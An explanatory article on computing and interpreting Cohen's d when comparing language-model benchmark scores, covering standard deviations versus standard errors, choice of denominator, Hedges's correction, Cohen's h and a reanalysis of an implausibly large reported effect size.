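# Cohen's d for comparing AI benchmark scores, and how to read it when the standard deviations are very unequal

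## Benchmark scores, averages and spread

Cohen's d measures how far apart two averages are. It divides the difference between them by a standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, so the result is in standard deviations rather than points, dollars or percent. The psychologist Jacob Cohen devised it for the behavioural sciences. AI researchers use it, mostly on benchmark scores, to compare two language models or the same model under two conditions.

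*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task plus a metric (a scoring rule) that together stand for some ability. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Each word problem is one item. A run is one complete pass of a model over the benchmark, or over a single long task. Two runs of the same model can give different scores because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. However, *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, reports that some variation persists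 even at temperature zero. One cause is the way a provider's servers batch requests.

A single answer or run can be scored in several ways. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. About a fifth gave partial credit, and 17% used a language model to grade some of the answers. Other scores have no fixed maximum. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. Leaderboards usually report averages. An exact-match score of 80% is the average of many ones and zeros, and the Vending-Bench 2 figures are averages over five runs.

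### Spread of the scores, uncertainty of the average

Suppose a judge grades five answers on a scale from 0 to 10 and gives 4, 4, 6, 8 and 8. The mean, or average, is 30/5 = 6. The distances from the mean are −2, −2, 0, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 16. Dividing 16 by 4 gives the variance, 4. The divisor is one less than the number of scores because the mean comes from the same five scores, which makes the distances from it a little too small. The standard deviation, or SD, is the square root of the variance. Here it is 2, so a typical answer lies about 2 grade points from the mean.

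The standard error (SE) estimates how far the average would typically move if the evaluator drew five other items of the same kind. It is the SD divided by the square root of the number of scores, here 2/√5 = 0.89. If the evaluator graded twenty answers, four times as many, and their SD was again 2, the SE would be 2/√20 = 0.45, half as large. More items make the average more precise, but they do not make the scores less spread out.

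*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a shortcut for calculating the SD when items are marked right or wrong. If a model gets a share p of the items right, the SD is √(p(1 − p)). At 80% correct, that is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40, or 40 percentage points, however long the benchmark is. The SD is this large because each item scores either 0 or 100. The SE, however, shrinks as the number of items grows. For a model scoring 80%, it would be 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python coding problems, and 0.6 points on the 5,000 problems of the mathematics benchmark MATH.

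Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of items gives the correct standard error (SE) only if the items are independent, and sometimes they are not. In the reading benchmark DROP, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. Miller calculated an SE of 0.44 points for DROP with the ordinary formula and 1.34 points with a formula that allows for the grouping.

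Published tables often give a mean followed by ± and a second number, which may be an SD or an SE. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a score of $15,514.70 ± $1,074 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has $11,181.87 ± $2,094. If the $1,074 is the SD of the five runs, the SE of Astra's average is $480. If it is the SE, single runs have an SD of about $2,400. An effect size based on the wrong reading will be off by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The conference checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes an instruction to make clear whether error bars show the SD or the SE.

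The SE defined above treats the items as a sample from a larger stock of possible items, which may or may not be what an evaluator wants. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that one percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on exactly the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to them. The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from the model's inconsistency between attempts at the same item. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because of the chance involved in which items ended up in the benchmark, so its confidence interval (a range of plausible values, usually the average plus or minus 1.96 SEs) is wider. According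 to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary SD/√n fits generalized accuracy and overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy.

The same announcement shows how little an average reveals about spread. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one on whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when they met the same question again, but their performance varied more from question to question. So "the SD" in a paper may mean the spread across items or the spread across repeated attempts, and the two can be very different.

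### The shape of the scatter

What you can infer from an SD also depends on the shape of the distribution, meaning how often each score occurs. The normal distribution is a symmetrical bell in which most scores lie close to the mean and scores become steadily rarer further out. About 68% of scores fall within one SD of the mean and about 95% within two. A distribution is skewed when one side stretches out further than the other, as with incomes. It has heavy tails when extreme scores are much more common than in a normal distribution. A score more than four SDs from the mean occurs about once in 16,000 draws from a normal distribution, but may occur once every few hundred draws from a heavy-tailed one.

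Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is small enough that readers can see the skew in its scores without calculating it. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. All fifteen businesses lost money. The median in the table below is the middle of each model's five scores.

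| Model | Profit of each business ($) | Mean | Median | SD | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −18, −30, −64, −81, −254 | −89 | −64 | 95 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −95, −104, −134, −177, −503 | −203 | −134 | 171 | 76 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −130, −265, −273, −303, −311 | −256 | −273 | 73 | 33 |

Four of Astra's five businesses did better than its average, because a single loss of $254 pulls the average down. That loss also accounts for most of the SD, which is 95 for all five businesses but 29 for the other four. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same pattern on a larger scale. Gemini 4 Neon has the opposite pattern, with one comparatively mild loss pulling its average up. Five scores per model are too few to tell whether these patterns are lasting traits of the models or accidents of one week.

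By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores is nearly normally distributed, even when every score is zero or one. Miller's confidence intervals rely on this. An evaluator with a thousand independent items can therefore trust the SE without worrying much about how the scores are distributed. The SD describes the spread of the individual scores, and a longer benchmark doesn't make those scores more normally distributed. If a model gets 95% of its items right, the SD is 22 points, and an error bar of one SD around the average would reach 117%. This matters for Cohen's d because its denominator is an SD.

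### Whether a gap is real, and how big it is

When one model's average is higher than another's, a significance test helps researchers judge whether the gap would hold up in a new sample of items and runs. The test compares the gap with its standard error (SE). The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which for a large sample means a gap of at least about two SEs. A significant gap can still be too small to matter, so researchers also report an effect size, which measures how large the gap is. The simplest effect size is the raw difference between the averages, in the benchmark's own units.

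Miller uses an invented example to show that a small gap can be significant when larger ones are not. A model called Galleon leads its rival Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH but trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in many languages. Miller compares the models item by item, which shrinks the standard error of the gap when both models tend to do well on the same items. The standard errors are 0.7 points on MATH, 2.1 on HumanEval and 1.7 on MGSM. Only the MATH gap is significant, and the other two could easily be noise.

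Conversely, with enough items, almost any gap becomes significant. Suppose two models score 80% and 82%, each on its own set of 400 items. The SE of the gap is 2.8 points and the p-value is about 0.47, so there is no good evidence that the models differ. With 10,000 items each and the same two averages, the p-value falls to about 0.0003. A tiny p-value might therefore come from a large difference or just from a long benchmark.

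Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, reanalyses a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. Scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

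Once a gap is established, the raw difference is often all a reader needs, as long as the units are meaningful. Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 on Vending-Bench 2 is $4,333. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, so the lead is about 7% of that. Raw differences can't be compared directly across benchmarks with different units, such as $4,333 on Vending-Bench 2 and 2.5 points on MATH.

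Two scores can both be percentages and still be on different scales. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists two figures for GPT-6 Astra on the same 30 programming tasks. Its pass rate, the share of tasks it fully solved, was 28.0%, and its completion rate, which credits how close each attempt came to a full solution, was 82.2%. A ten-point lead in pass rate means three more tasks solved, while a ten-point lead in completion rate might come from getting slightly further on every task without finishing any.

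Cohen's d removes the units by dividing the raw difference between two average scores by an SD of the scores. For example, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports d for measures of how similar a model's answers are to one another, where few readers can judge the size of a raw difference. For right-or-wrong outcomes, it reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of success under two conditions.

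Dividing the gap by a standard deviation makes the result depend on the spread as well. In the table of business losses above, Claude Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Neon by $54 on average, which is 0.31 of Claude's SD but 0.73 of Gemini's. What does this division add to the raw difference, and when does it mislead?

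## How Cohen's d is computed and read

Jacob Cohen developed d while working on statistical power, the probability that a study gets a significant result when a real effect exists. In 1962 he published a survey of one year's articles in the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*. The average article had a 48% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) compared to a coin toss. Psychologists could have calculated this chance before running a study, but the method was scattered across difficult mathematical papers, so Cohen wrote a handbook of tables, first published in 1969. AI papers usually cite the second edition, *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988).

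Cohen's d has no units, so the same table can be used to plan a comparison of IQs or of body weights. Cohen also thought that dividing by an SD helped with scales whose points mean little outside one study. Suppose two religious groups average 280 and 270 on a questionnaire about the United Nations. The ten-point difference is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much a point is. The groups are a tenth of an SD apart (d = 0.1) if individual scores have an SD of 100, but two SDs apart (d = 2) if the SD is 5.

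### The pooled formula

Cohen's d for two groups of scores is

d = (M₁ − M₂) / sₚ

where

sₚ = √( [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

M₁ and M₂ are the averages of the two groups, s₁ and s₂ their SDs, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of scores. The denominator, sₚ, is the pooled SD, which is the square root of the average of s₁² and s₂², weighted by n₁ − 1 and n₂ − 1. Delacre, Lakens and colleagues explain the weights in *Why Hedges’ g∗s based on the non-pooled standard deviation should be reported*. If both groups come from populations with the same SD, s₁ and s₂ both estimate that SD, and the larger group gives the better estimate. With an SD of 12 from 50 scores and an SD of 10 from 200 scores, the pooled SD is 10.4, much closer to 10 than to 12.

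Cohen's d assumes that each group is a sample of independent scores from a normal distribution, and that the two distributions have the same SD but possibly different means. Under this model, d estimates the distance between the means in units of that SD. The formula can be applied to any two lists of numbers, so the value of d doesn't show whether the assumptions hold. Delacre and colleagues think equal SDs are so rare in psychology that researchers should use a different denominator by default.

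The example for the rest of this section fits the model exactly. Model A and model B each work on 50 tasks of their own, drawn from the same large stock, and a judge grades every answer from 0 to 100. A averages 72, B averages 66, and both have an SD of 12. The pooled variance is (49 × 144 + 49 × 144)/98 = 144, so the pooled SD is also 12, and

d = (72 − 66)/12 = 0.5

A d of 0.5 means A's average is half an SD above B's. Subtracting in the other order gives −0.5, and only the sign changes. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), a study of why language models give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly, reports negative values of d because of the subtraction order and tells readers to look at the magnitude.

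In practice both models usually answer the same tasks. The formula above still gives 0.5, but the links to t and to the standard error below hold only when the models answer separate sets of tasks.

### From d to t

The t-test, the usual significance test for two averages, divides the raw difference by its SE, which is sₚ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). In the example that is 12 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2.4 points, so t = 6/2.4 = 2.5. Since (M₁ − M₂)/sₚ is d, the formula for t becomes

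t = d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = d × √(n₁n₂/N)

where N is the total number of scores, n₁ + n₂. Here √(50 × 50/100) = 5, and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, the same as before. The p-value is about 0.014.

You can also rearrange the formula to get d from a paper that reports only t and the number of scores in each group. For two groups of equal size, d = 2t/√N, where N is the total number of scores. In the example, d = 2 × 2.5/√100 = 0.5.

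In the formula, t depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of data. Suppose A and B were only 0.6 points apart, with the same SD of 12, but each had worked on 5,000 tasks. Then d would be 0.05 and t would be 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. A six-point lead on 50 tasks has the same t and almost the same p-value, although the lead is ten times as large. Cohen complained that behavioural scientists too often judged the size of an effect by its t.

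### Hedges's correction

On average, d comes out slightly too large. Its denominator is an estimate, and errors in the estimate don't cancel out. If the sample SD is 20% too small, d is 25% too large, but if the SD is 20% too large, d is only 17% too small. Larry Hedges, a statistician who wrote his doctoral thesis on combining experiments with different measurement scales, worked out a correction in 1981. In its usual approximate form, it is

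g = d × (1 − 3/(4N − 9))

With 100 scores in total, the correction factor is 1 − 3/391 = 0.992, so a d of 0.5 becomes a Hedges's g of 0.496, a negligible change. But agent benchmarks often have only a few runs per model. With five runs for each of two models, N is 10, the factor is 1 − 3/31 = 0.90, and the same d shrinks to a g of 0.45.

Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2018), in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I*, checked the correction by simulating thousands of experiments in which the true effect was 0.666. On average, d was clearly too high with four or eight scores per group, but the excess was negligible beyond 16 per group. The average g stayed between 0.662 and 0.670 throughout. They recommend always reporting g, as does Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, since it takes no more work. *Spark-LLM-Eval*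 (2026), a framework for testing language models on large datasets, reports both d and g. Some researchers write "Hedges's g" for the uncorrected d, so with small samples it is worth checking which formula a paper used.

### How uncertain d is

Like an average, d would come out differently with another sample of tasks. Its standard error is approximately

SE = √( (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)) )

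For A and B this is √(100/2,500 + 0.25/200) = √(0.04 + 0.00125) = 0.20. The 0.04 reflects uncertainty about the two averages, and the 0.00125 reflects uncertainty about the SD. The SD term hardly matters here, but it grows with the square of d. If d were 3, it would be 0.045, larger than the term for the averages, and the SE would be 0.29.

The 95% confidence interval is d ± 1.96 SE, or roughly 0.1 to 0.9. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which tests whether language models can control their own internal representations, uses the same formulas for its intervals.

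An interval from 0.1 to 0.9 means A's true lead could be anywhere from about one point to almost eleven points on the benchmark. The evaluator has fairly good evidence that A is better but very little idea by how much. Narrowing the interval to d ± 0.1 would take about 800 tasks per model. With five runs per model and a d of 0.5, the same formula gives an interval from about −0.8 to 1.8, which is compatible with a big lead for either model.

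For groups that small, even the interval is unreliable. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau compared seven published formulas for the uncertainty of d. The one above underestimated the variance of d (the SE squared) by about 19% on average in groups of 3 to 20 scores, but by only about 2% in groups of 20 to 100. An exact method uses a skewed distribution called the noncentral t and needs a computer, but they found that simple symmetrical intervals do just as well once each group has more than 20 scores.

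### Three readings of d = 0.5

Cohen's d is hard to judge intuitively, even for experts. Schuetze and Yan (2023), in *Psychology Faculty Overestimate the Magnitude of Cohen's d Effect Sizes*, asked 261 psychology faculty to judge by eye how much two distributions overlap at a given d, and to estimate d from pictures of overlapping distributions. The faculty overestimated d by about half a standard deviation (SD). Converting d to percentages makes it easier to interpret. If the scores are normal and both groups have the same SD, three percentages can be calculated exactly from d. All three use Φ(z), the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z SDs above its mean. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

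**Φ(d), which Cohen called U₃, is the share of the higher-scoring group that is above the other group's average.** B's average of 66 is half an SD below A's, so 69% of A's scores, or Φ(0.5), are above 66. By symmetry, 69% of B's scores are below A's average. If the models had the same average, both figures would be 50%.

**The overlap of the two curves is 2Φ(−d/2).** The bell curves for A and B cross at 69, halfway between the averages. About 40% of A's scores are below 69 and about 40% of B's are above it. These two tails make up the overlap, which is 2Φ(−0.25) ≈ 80% of the area under one curve.

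Cohen's own table implies an overlap of 67% for the same d, rather than 80%, a difference discussed in R-bloggers (2017). Both numbers are correct, because Cohen divided the shared area by the total area the two curves cover, and 0.80/(2 − 0.80) = 0.67.

**The probability of superiority is Φ(d/√2).** This is the chance that a randomly drawn score from one group beats a randomly drawn score from the other, with ties counting half. Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong introduced it in 1992 as the "common language" effect size. If we draw one score from A and one from B, A's score is 6 points higher on average. The difference has an SD of 12 × √2 = 17 points, because the variances of independent scores add up. A beats B when the difference is above zero, which has a probability of Φ(6/17) = Φ(0.354) = 64%. Without the √2, the result is 69%, which is the share of A's scores above B's *average*. That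 share is higher because it leaves out the variation in B's scores.

The table gives the three readings for the example's d and for both ends of its confidence interval. For comparison, it also gives them for d = 0 and d = 2.

| d | Share of A above B's average | Overlap | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 96% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 80% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 65% | 74% |
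| 2 | 98% | 32% | 92% |

So after 50 tasks per model, the data are compatible with A beating B on 53% of random draws or on 74%.

These percentages assume that both sets of scores are normal with equal SDs, and they don't follow from the formula for d alone. They can be very wrong when the scores aren't normal. Suppose A scores 76 on nine tasks out of ten and 36 on the rest, while B scores 70 on nine out of ten and 30 on the rest. The averages are again 72 and 66, both SDs are 12, and d is 0.5. But now 90% of A's scores are above B's average, the two sets of scores have no value in common, and a random score of A beats a random score of B 91% of the time. An evaluator who has the individual scores can avoid the assumption by counting wins across all 2,500 pairs of an A score and a B score, but someone who has only a published d has to rely on it.

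Cohen warned that the overlap measures, including U₃, no longer hold in general when the two populations have unequal SDs.

Cohen's d can also be converted into the share of the variance in scores that comes from the difference between the models, without assuming normal distributions. The average of all 100 scores is 69, and each model's average is 3 points away from it. This adds 3² = 9 to the variance of 144 within each model, for a total of 153. The difference between the models therefore accounts for 9/153, or about 6%, of the variance. For two groups of equal size, this share is d²/(d² + 4).

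### What d was for, and why AI evaluators use it

Researchers first used d to plan studies. A researcher guesses how large the effect will be and looks up how many scores the study needs. If the true d is 0.5 and each model gets 50 tasks, Cohen's table gives a power of 70% at the usual 0.05 level, so three out of ten such evaluations would miss the difference. Reaching the conventional target of 80% takes 64 tasks per model. For the same power, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*, a table from a brain science unit in Cambridge, lists 393 scores per group for a d of 0.2 and 1,568 for a d of 0.1. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of scores needed. Intuition is a bad guide to sample size. Cohen (1990) remembered a fellow doctoral student who deliberately used only 20 cases per group to show off his skill with small-sample statistics, which gave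 him a 33% chance of detecting a medium effect.

The second use is combining studies that measured the same thing on different scales. Lakens gives the example of one study with 7-point scales and another with 9-point scales. Averaging their raw differences wouldn't make sense, but their values of d can be averaged if both studies calculated d the same way and their SDs are comparable. The statistician Gene Glass popularized d for this purpose in the 1970s. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), which compares results across datasets of text showing distorted thinking, notes that psychologists and medical researchers routinely report effect sizes, while machine learning researchers have largely neglected them.

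The main argument for using d in AI evaluation is that t grows with the square root of the number of tasks, even if the models stay the same, and tasks are often easy to add. With d fixed at 0.5, t is 2.5 for 50 tasks per model, 7.9 for 500 and 25 for 5,000. *Spark-LLM-Eval*, which used test datasets of up to 100,000 examples, reports effect sizes for this reason. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), a study of bias in benchmarks that language models generate and grade, recommends d because it is independent of sample size.

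Adding items to a benchmark doesn't increase d, but it does make the estimate more precise, so a d from 50 tasks deserves much less trust than the same d from 5,000. If evaluators ran models A and B through their 50 tasks ten times and counted the results as 500 independent scores per model, t would rise from 2.5 to about 7.9. Cohen's d would stay close to 0.5, but its confidence interval would be far too narrow, because there would still be only 50 different tasks per model.

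Even so, d does not replace the raw difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends natural units such as milliseconds or percent where they exist, and suggests d mainly for comparing studies with different units. By that standard, an evaluator comparing A and B should report the six-point difference and its interval first. The d of 0.5 becomes useful for comparing that lead with one on another benchmark, and that comparison depends heavily on which SD each evaluator divided by.

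## Which standard deviation goes in the denominator of an AI comparison

Suppose model A answers 72% of a benchmark's items correctly and model B answers 70%. To get a d, an evaluator divides the 2-point difference by an SD. AI papers take that SD from single items, from repeated runs, from the differences between two models on the same items, or from differences across a group of models. They call the result Cohen's d in each case, but for these two models it can be 0.04 or 4, depending on the SD.

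### Single items and whole runs

Suppose two models' scores differ by 2 points on a benchmark where every item scores 0 or 100. At around 70% correct, the SD across items is about 45 points, so d = 2/45 = 0.04. If the evaluator runs each model through the whole benchmark five times, and a model's overall score varies from run to run with an SD of 0.5 points, dividing by that SD gives d = 2/0.5 = 4.

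Run totals vary so little because lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out over a long benchmark, and because the differences in item difficulty, which cause most of the spread across items, are the same in every run. If a model has probability pᵢ of getting item i right, the variance between its attempts at that item is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If w is the average of this variance over all n items, the SD of a run's total, expressed as the fraction of items correct, is √(w/n).

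Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured w in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* for 16 models that each tried 99 recent programming problems five times. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so w was small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 53.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 41.6%. Both models' SDs across single attempts are close to 50 points, so d is about 0.24. The estimates of w imply run-to-run SDs of about 2 points, which makes d about 6.

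A d that uses the standard deviation over runs is a poor guide to how the models would do on new problems. Sonnet 4.5 led the next model in the ranking, DeepSeek-V3.2, by 4.6 points, which gives a d of about 2 with the standard deviation over runs and 0.09 with the standard deviation over problems. Zhou and colleagues could not tell, at the usual 95% level, which model would do better on new problems of the same kind. The same was true of 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

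The formula √(w/n) also means a d over runs grows with benchmark length. With four times as many items of the same kind, the run-to-run SD halves and d doubles, although neither model has changed. Evaluators adopted d largely because it doesn't grow with the number of items, and a d over runs lacks that advantage. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, the average SD over three runs was 0.2 points or less on several large benchmarks, but as high as 4.2 points for one model on another benchmark. A two-point lead would be a d of at least 10 with an SD of 0.2 or less, and about 0.5 with an SD of 4.2. The SD can also vary a lot between models on one benchmark, and it ranged from 0.31 to 3.03 points across eleven models on *LED-BENCH* (2026), a test of reading engineering drawings.

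Three runs are also too few to estimate an SD precisely. If run totals are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true SD goes from about half to about six times the measured value.

Still, the run is the natural unit when each run produces one score that people care about, such as the final bank balance on Vending-Bench 2. You can then use d, computed with the standard deviation across runs, to estimate how often one run of A would beat one run of B. For the two models at 72% and 70%, a d of 4 means A's total beats B's in 99.8% of pairs of runs, if the totals are normally distributed. If you compare one random answer from each model, A wins 51% of the time, counting ties as half.

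Someone comparing two ways of training a model may need another SD, that of scores across training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a model several times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training data. The scores varied about twice as much as the uncertainty from having only 1,000 test items would suggest. The models always picked their most probable next word, so retesting any one trained model would have given almost identical results. Dividing by the SD of those repeated tests would produce an enormous d and leave out the main source of uncertainty about which training method is better.

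### Differences on the same items

Two models usually answer the same items, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Suppose a judge grades answers from 0 to 100, A leads B by 4 points on average, and both have an SD of 20 across items. The ordinary formula gives d = 4/20 = 0.20. The paired version first subtracts B's grade from A's on each item, then divides the average difference by the SD of those differences. That SD is

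s_diff = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)

where r is the correlation between the two models' grades, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. With r = 0.9, s_diff = √(400 + 400 − 720) = 8.9, and the paired d is 4/8.9 = 0.45. Statisticians often write it as d_z. When both models have the same SD, d_z = d/√(2(1 − r)), so the two versions agree only if r is 0.5.

| Correlation r | SD of the differences | Ordinary d | Paired d | Chance that A beats B on the same item |
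|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 2.8 | 0.20 | 1.41 | 92% |

The last column assumes normally distributed differences. The paired d measures how consistently A is ahead on the same items, while the ordinary d compares the lead with the spread of grades across items. Grades from two versions of one model are often more strongly correlated than grades from different companies' models. A four-point lead over another version of the same model can therefore have a much higher paired d than a four-point lead over another company's model.

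Statisticians disagree about whether the paired version, d_z, is a fair effect size. In an example from Lakens, ten ratings of one film average 8.7 and ten ratings of another average 7.7. These ratings give a d of 1.13 if twenty people each rated one film, but the same ratings give a d_z of 1.50 if ten people rated both. Critics argue that the correlation between paired scores makes an effect easier to detect without making it larger, so d_z overstates it. Lakens thinks d_z is defensible when the question is about change within individuals, but generally prefers to divide by the average of the two SDs, which allows comparisons with studies that used separate groups.

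For planning a study, though, d_z is the right number, because the paired t-test depends on it (t = d_z × √n, where n is the number of pairs). To detect the difference between the films with 95% power, a researcher would need 44 people if each rated one film, but only 8 if each rated both.

The denominator may depend on a software setting. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides by the pooled SD if the user marks numeric scores as unpaired, and by the SD of the differences if the user marks them as paired. The tool can also flag effect sizes above a chosen threshold, so the same lead on the same answers could be flagged under one setting but not the other.

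### Differences across models

In some papers each model contributes a single number. Bernard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *EQUATOR*, wanted to know how much a strict automatic grader lowers scores on open-ended reasoning questions. Their grader is a small language model that compares each answer with an answer key and gives 100 or 0, with no partial credit. They took nine models that people had already graded and compared each model's two averages. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 57.5 to 41.1. The drops ranged from 12 to 34 points, with an average of 20.38 and an SD of 7.16, so

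d = 20.38/7.16 = 2.85

The SD of 7.16 measures how much the drop varies from one model to another. If all nine models had lost exactly one point, the SD would be zero and d would be infinite. A d of 2.85 therefore means the strict grader lowered every model's score by a fairly similar amount and would probably lower a tenth model's too.

Bernard and colleagues also list the SD of each model's single answers, which ranges from 32 to 49 points. With those SDs, the drop is d = 0.39 for GPT-4o and d = 0.90 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the smallest of the nine d values is 0.30. It is hard to justify their reading of 2.85 as a very large effect on Cohen's scale when the average drop is about half the SD of single answers.

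In the other experiment, thirteen models dropped by an average of 11.59 points, with a d of 1.07. The average drop in the nine-model experiment was 1.8 times as large in points but 2.7 times as large in d, because the size of the drop varied less among the nine models.

### Right-or-wrong scores and Cohen's h

Since the SD of right-or-wrong scores, √(p(1 − p)), depends only on the accuracy p, anyone who knows two models' accuracies can work out d, at least when both models answered equally many items. Two different accuracies also generally have different SDs, which conflicts with d's assumption that the SDs are equal. (The exceptions are pairs like 40% and 60%, which are equally far from 50%.)

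The same raw difference gives a larger d near the ends of the scale, where the SDs are smaller. At 50% and 54%, both SDs are about 50 points and d = 4/49.9 = 0.08. At 95% and 99%, the SDs are 21.8 and 9.9 points, the pooled SD is 16.9, and d = 4/16.9 = 0.24. This fits the intuition that going from 95% to 99% is a bigger achievement, since it removes 80% of the errors rather than 8%.

Cohen proposed a separate effect size for proportions, called h:

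h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The arcsine transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On the stretched scale, the SE of a model's accuracy is about 1/√n whatever the accuracy is, as if every item had an SD of 1. So h works like a d whose denominator is always 1. For 50% against 54%, h and d are both 0.08. For 95% against 99%, h is 0.25 and d is 0.24. They differ substantially only when the gap in accuracy is very large. For 1% against 99%, d is 9.8 but h is 2.7, and h can never exceed π (about 3.14).

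When items are scored right or wrong, the gap between two models also limits how large d can be. If the gap is g (as a fraction, so 34 points is 0.34) and both models answer the same number of items, the pooled SD is smallest when one model scores 0% or 100%. That model's variance is then zero and the other's is g(1 − g), so d can't exceed √(2g/(1 − g)). For a gap of 34 points, the limit is about 1.0. A d of 2 needs a gap of at least 67 points.

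The paired d is less predictable because it depends on how often the models disagree. When A alone is right on 6% of items and B alone on 4%, A leads by two points, the SD of the differences is 32 points, and the paired d is 0.06. If those figures are 2% and 0%, the lead is still two points, but the SD is 14 points and the paired d is 0.14.

### A reported d of 10.98

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five language models sort 200 news articles from the AG News dataset into four topics. Each prompt included zero to eight labelled examples before the article. For each topic, an F1 score combines the share of the topic's articles that the model found with the share of the model's labels for that topic that were correct. The paper used macro F1, the average of these scores over the topics. Llama 3.1 8B's macro F1 rose from 0.525 with no examples to 0.866 with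 two, and Dwivedi and Soni report d = 10.98 for this improvement.

They attribute the huge value partly to "near-zero variance at zero-shot", meaning that the model failed very consistently when it had no examples. They also warn that d assumes normally distributed scores and that readers should not take 10.98 as precise.

This model scored about 0.5, where right-or-wrong scores are as spread out as they can be. Such scores have almost no spread only when a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. The study's confidence intervals also imply a large spread. The interval for Llama 3.1 8B without examples runs from 0.461 to 0.589, the widest in the table. A 95% interval is about 3.92 SEs wide, so the SE is about 0.033, and multiplying by √200 gives an SD of about 0.46 per article.

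F1 is usually close to accuracy when the topics are about equally common, as they are here. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the SDs are 0.50 and 0.34, the pooled SD is 0.43, and the gap of 0.34 gives d = 0.34/0.43 = 0.80. By the limit above, a d of 10.98 would need a gap of at least 98 points. The reported value looks like the gap divided by an SE. The SE of an average over 200 articles is the SD divided by √200, so that division would give about 0.80 × √200 = 11.3, which is close to 10.98.

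The same calculation works for the other values of d in the study:

| Model | Change in F1 | Reported d | d from item SDs | That d × √200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 to 0.922 | 1.70 | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 to 0.897 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 to 0.866 | 10.98 | 0.80 | 11.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 to 0.695 | 5.3 | 0.46 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 to 0.635 | 8.1 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

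The last column is within 4% of the reported value for the three models that improved and about 20% too high for the two that got worse. The values calculated from the item SDs are much further off, since the reported values are 12 to 14 times as large.

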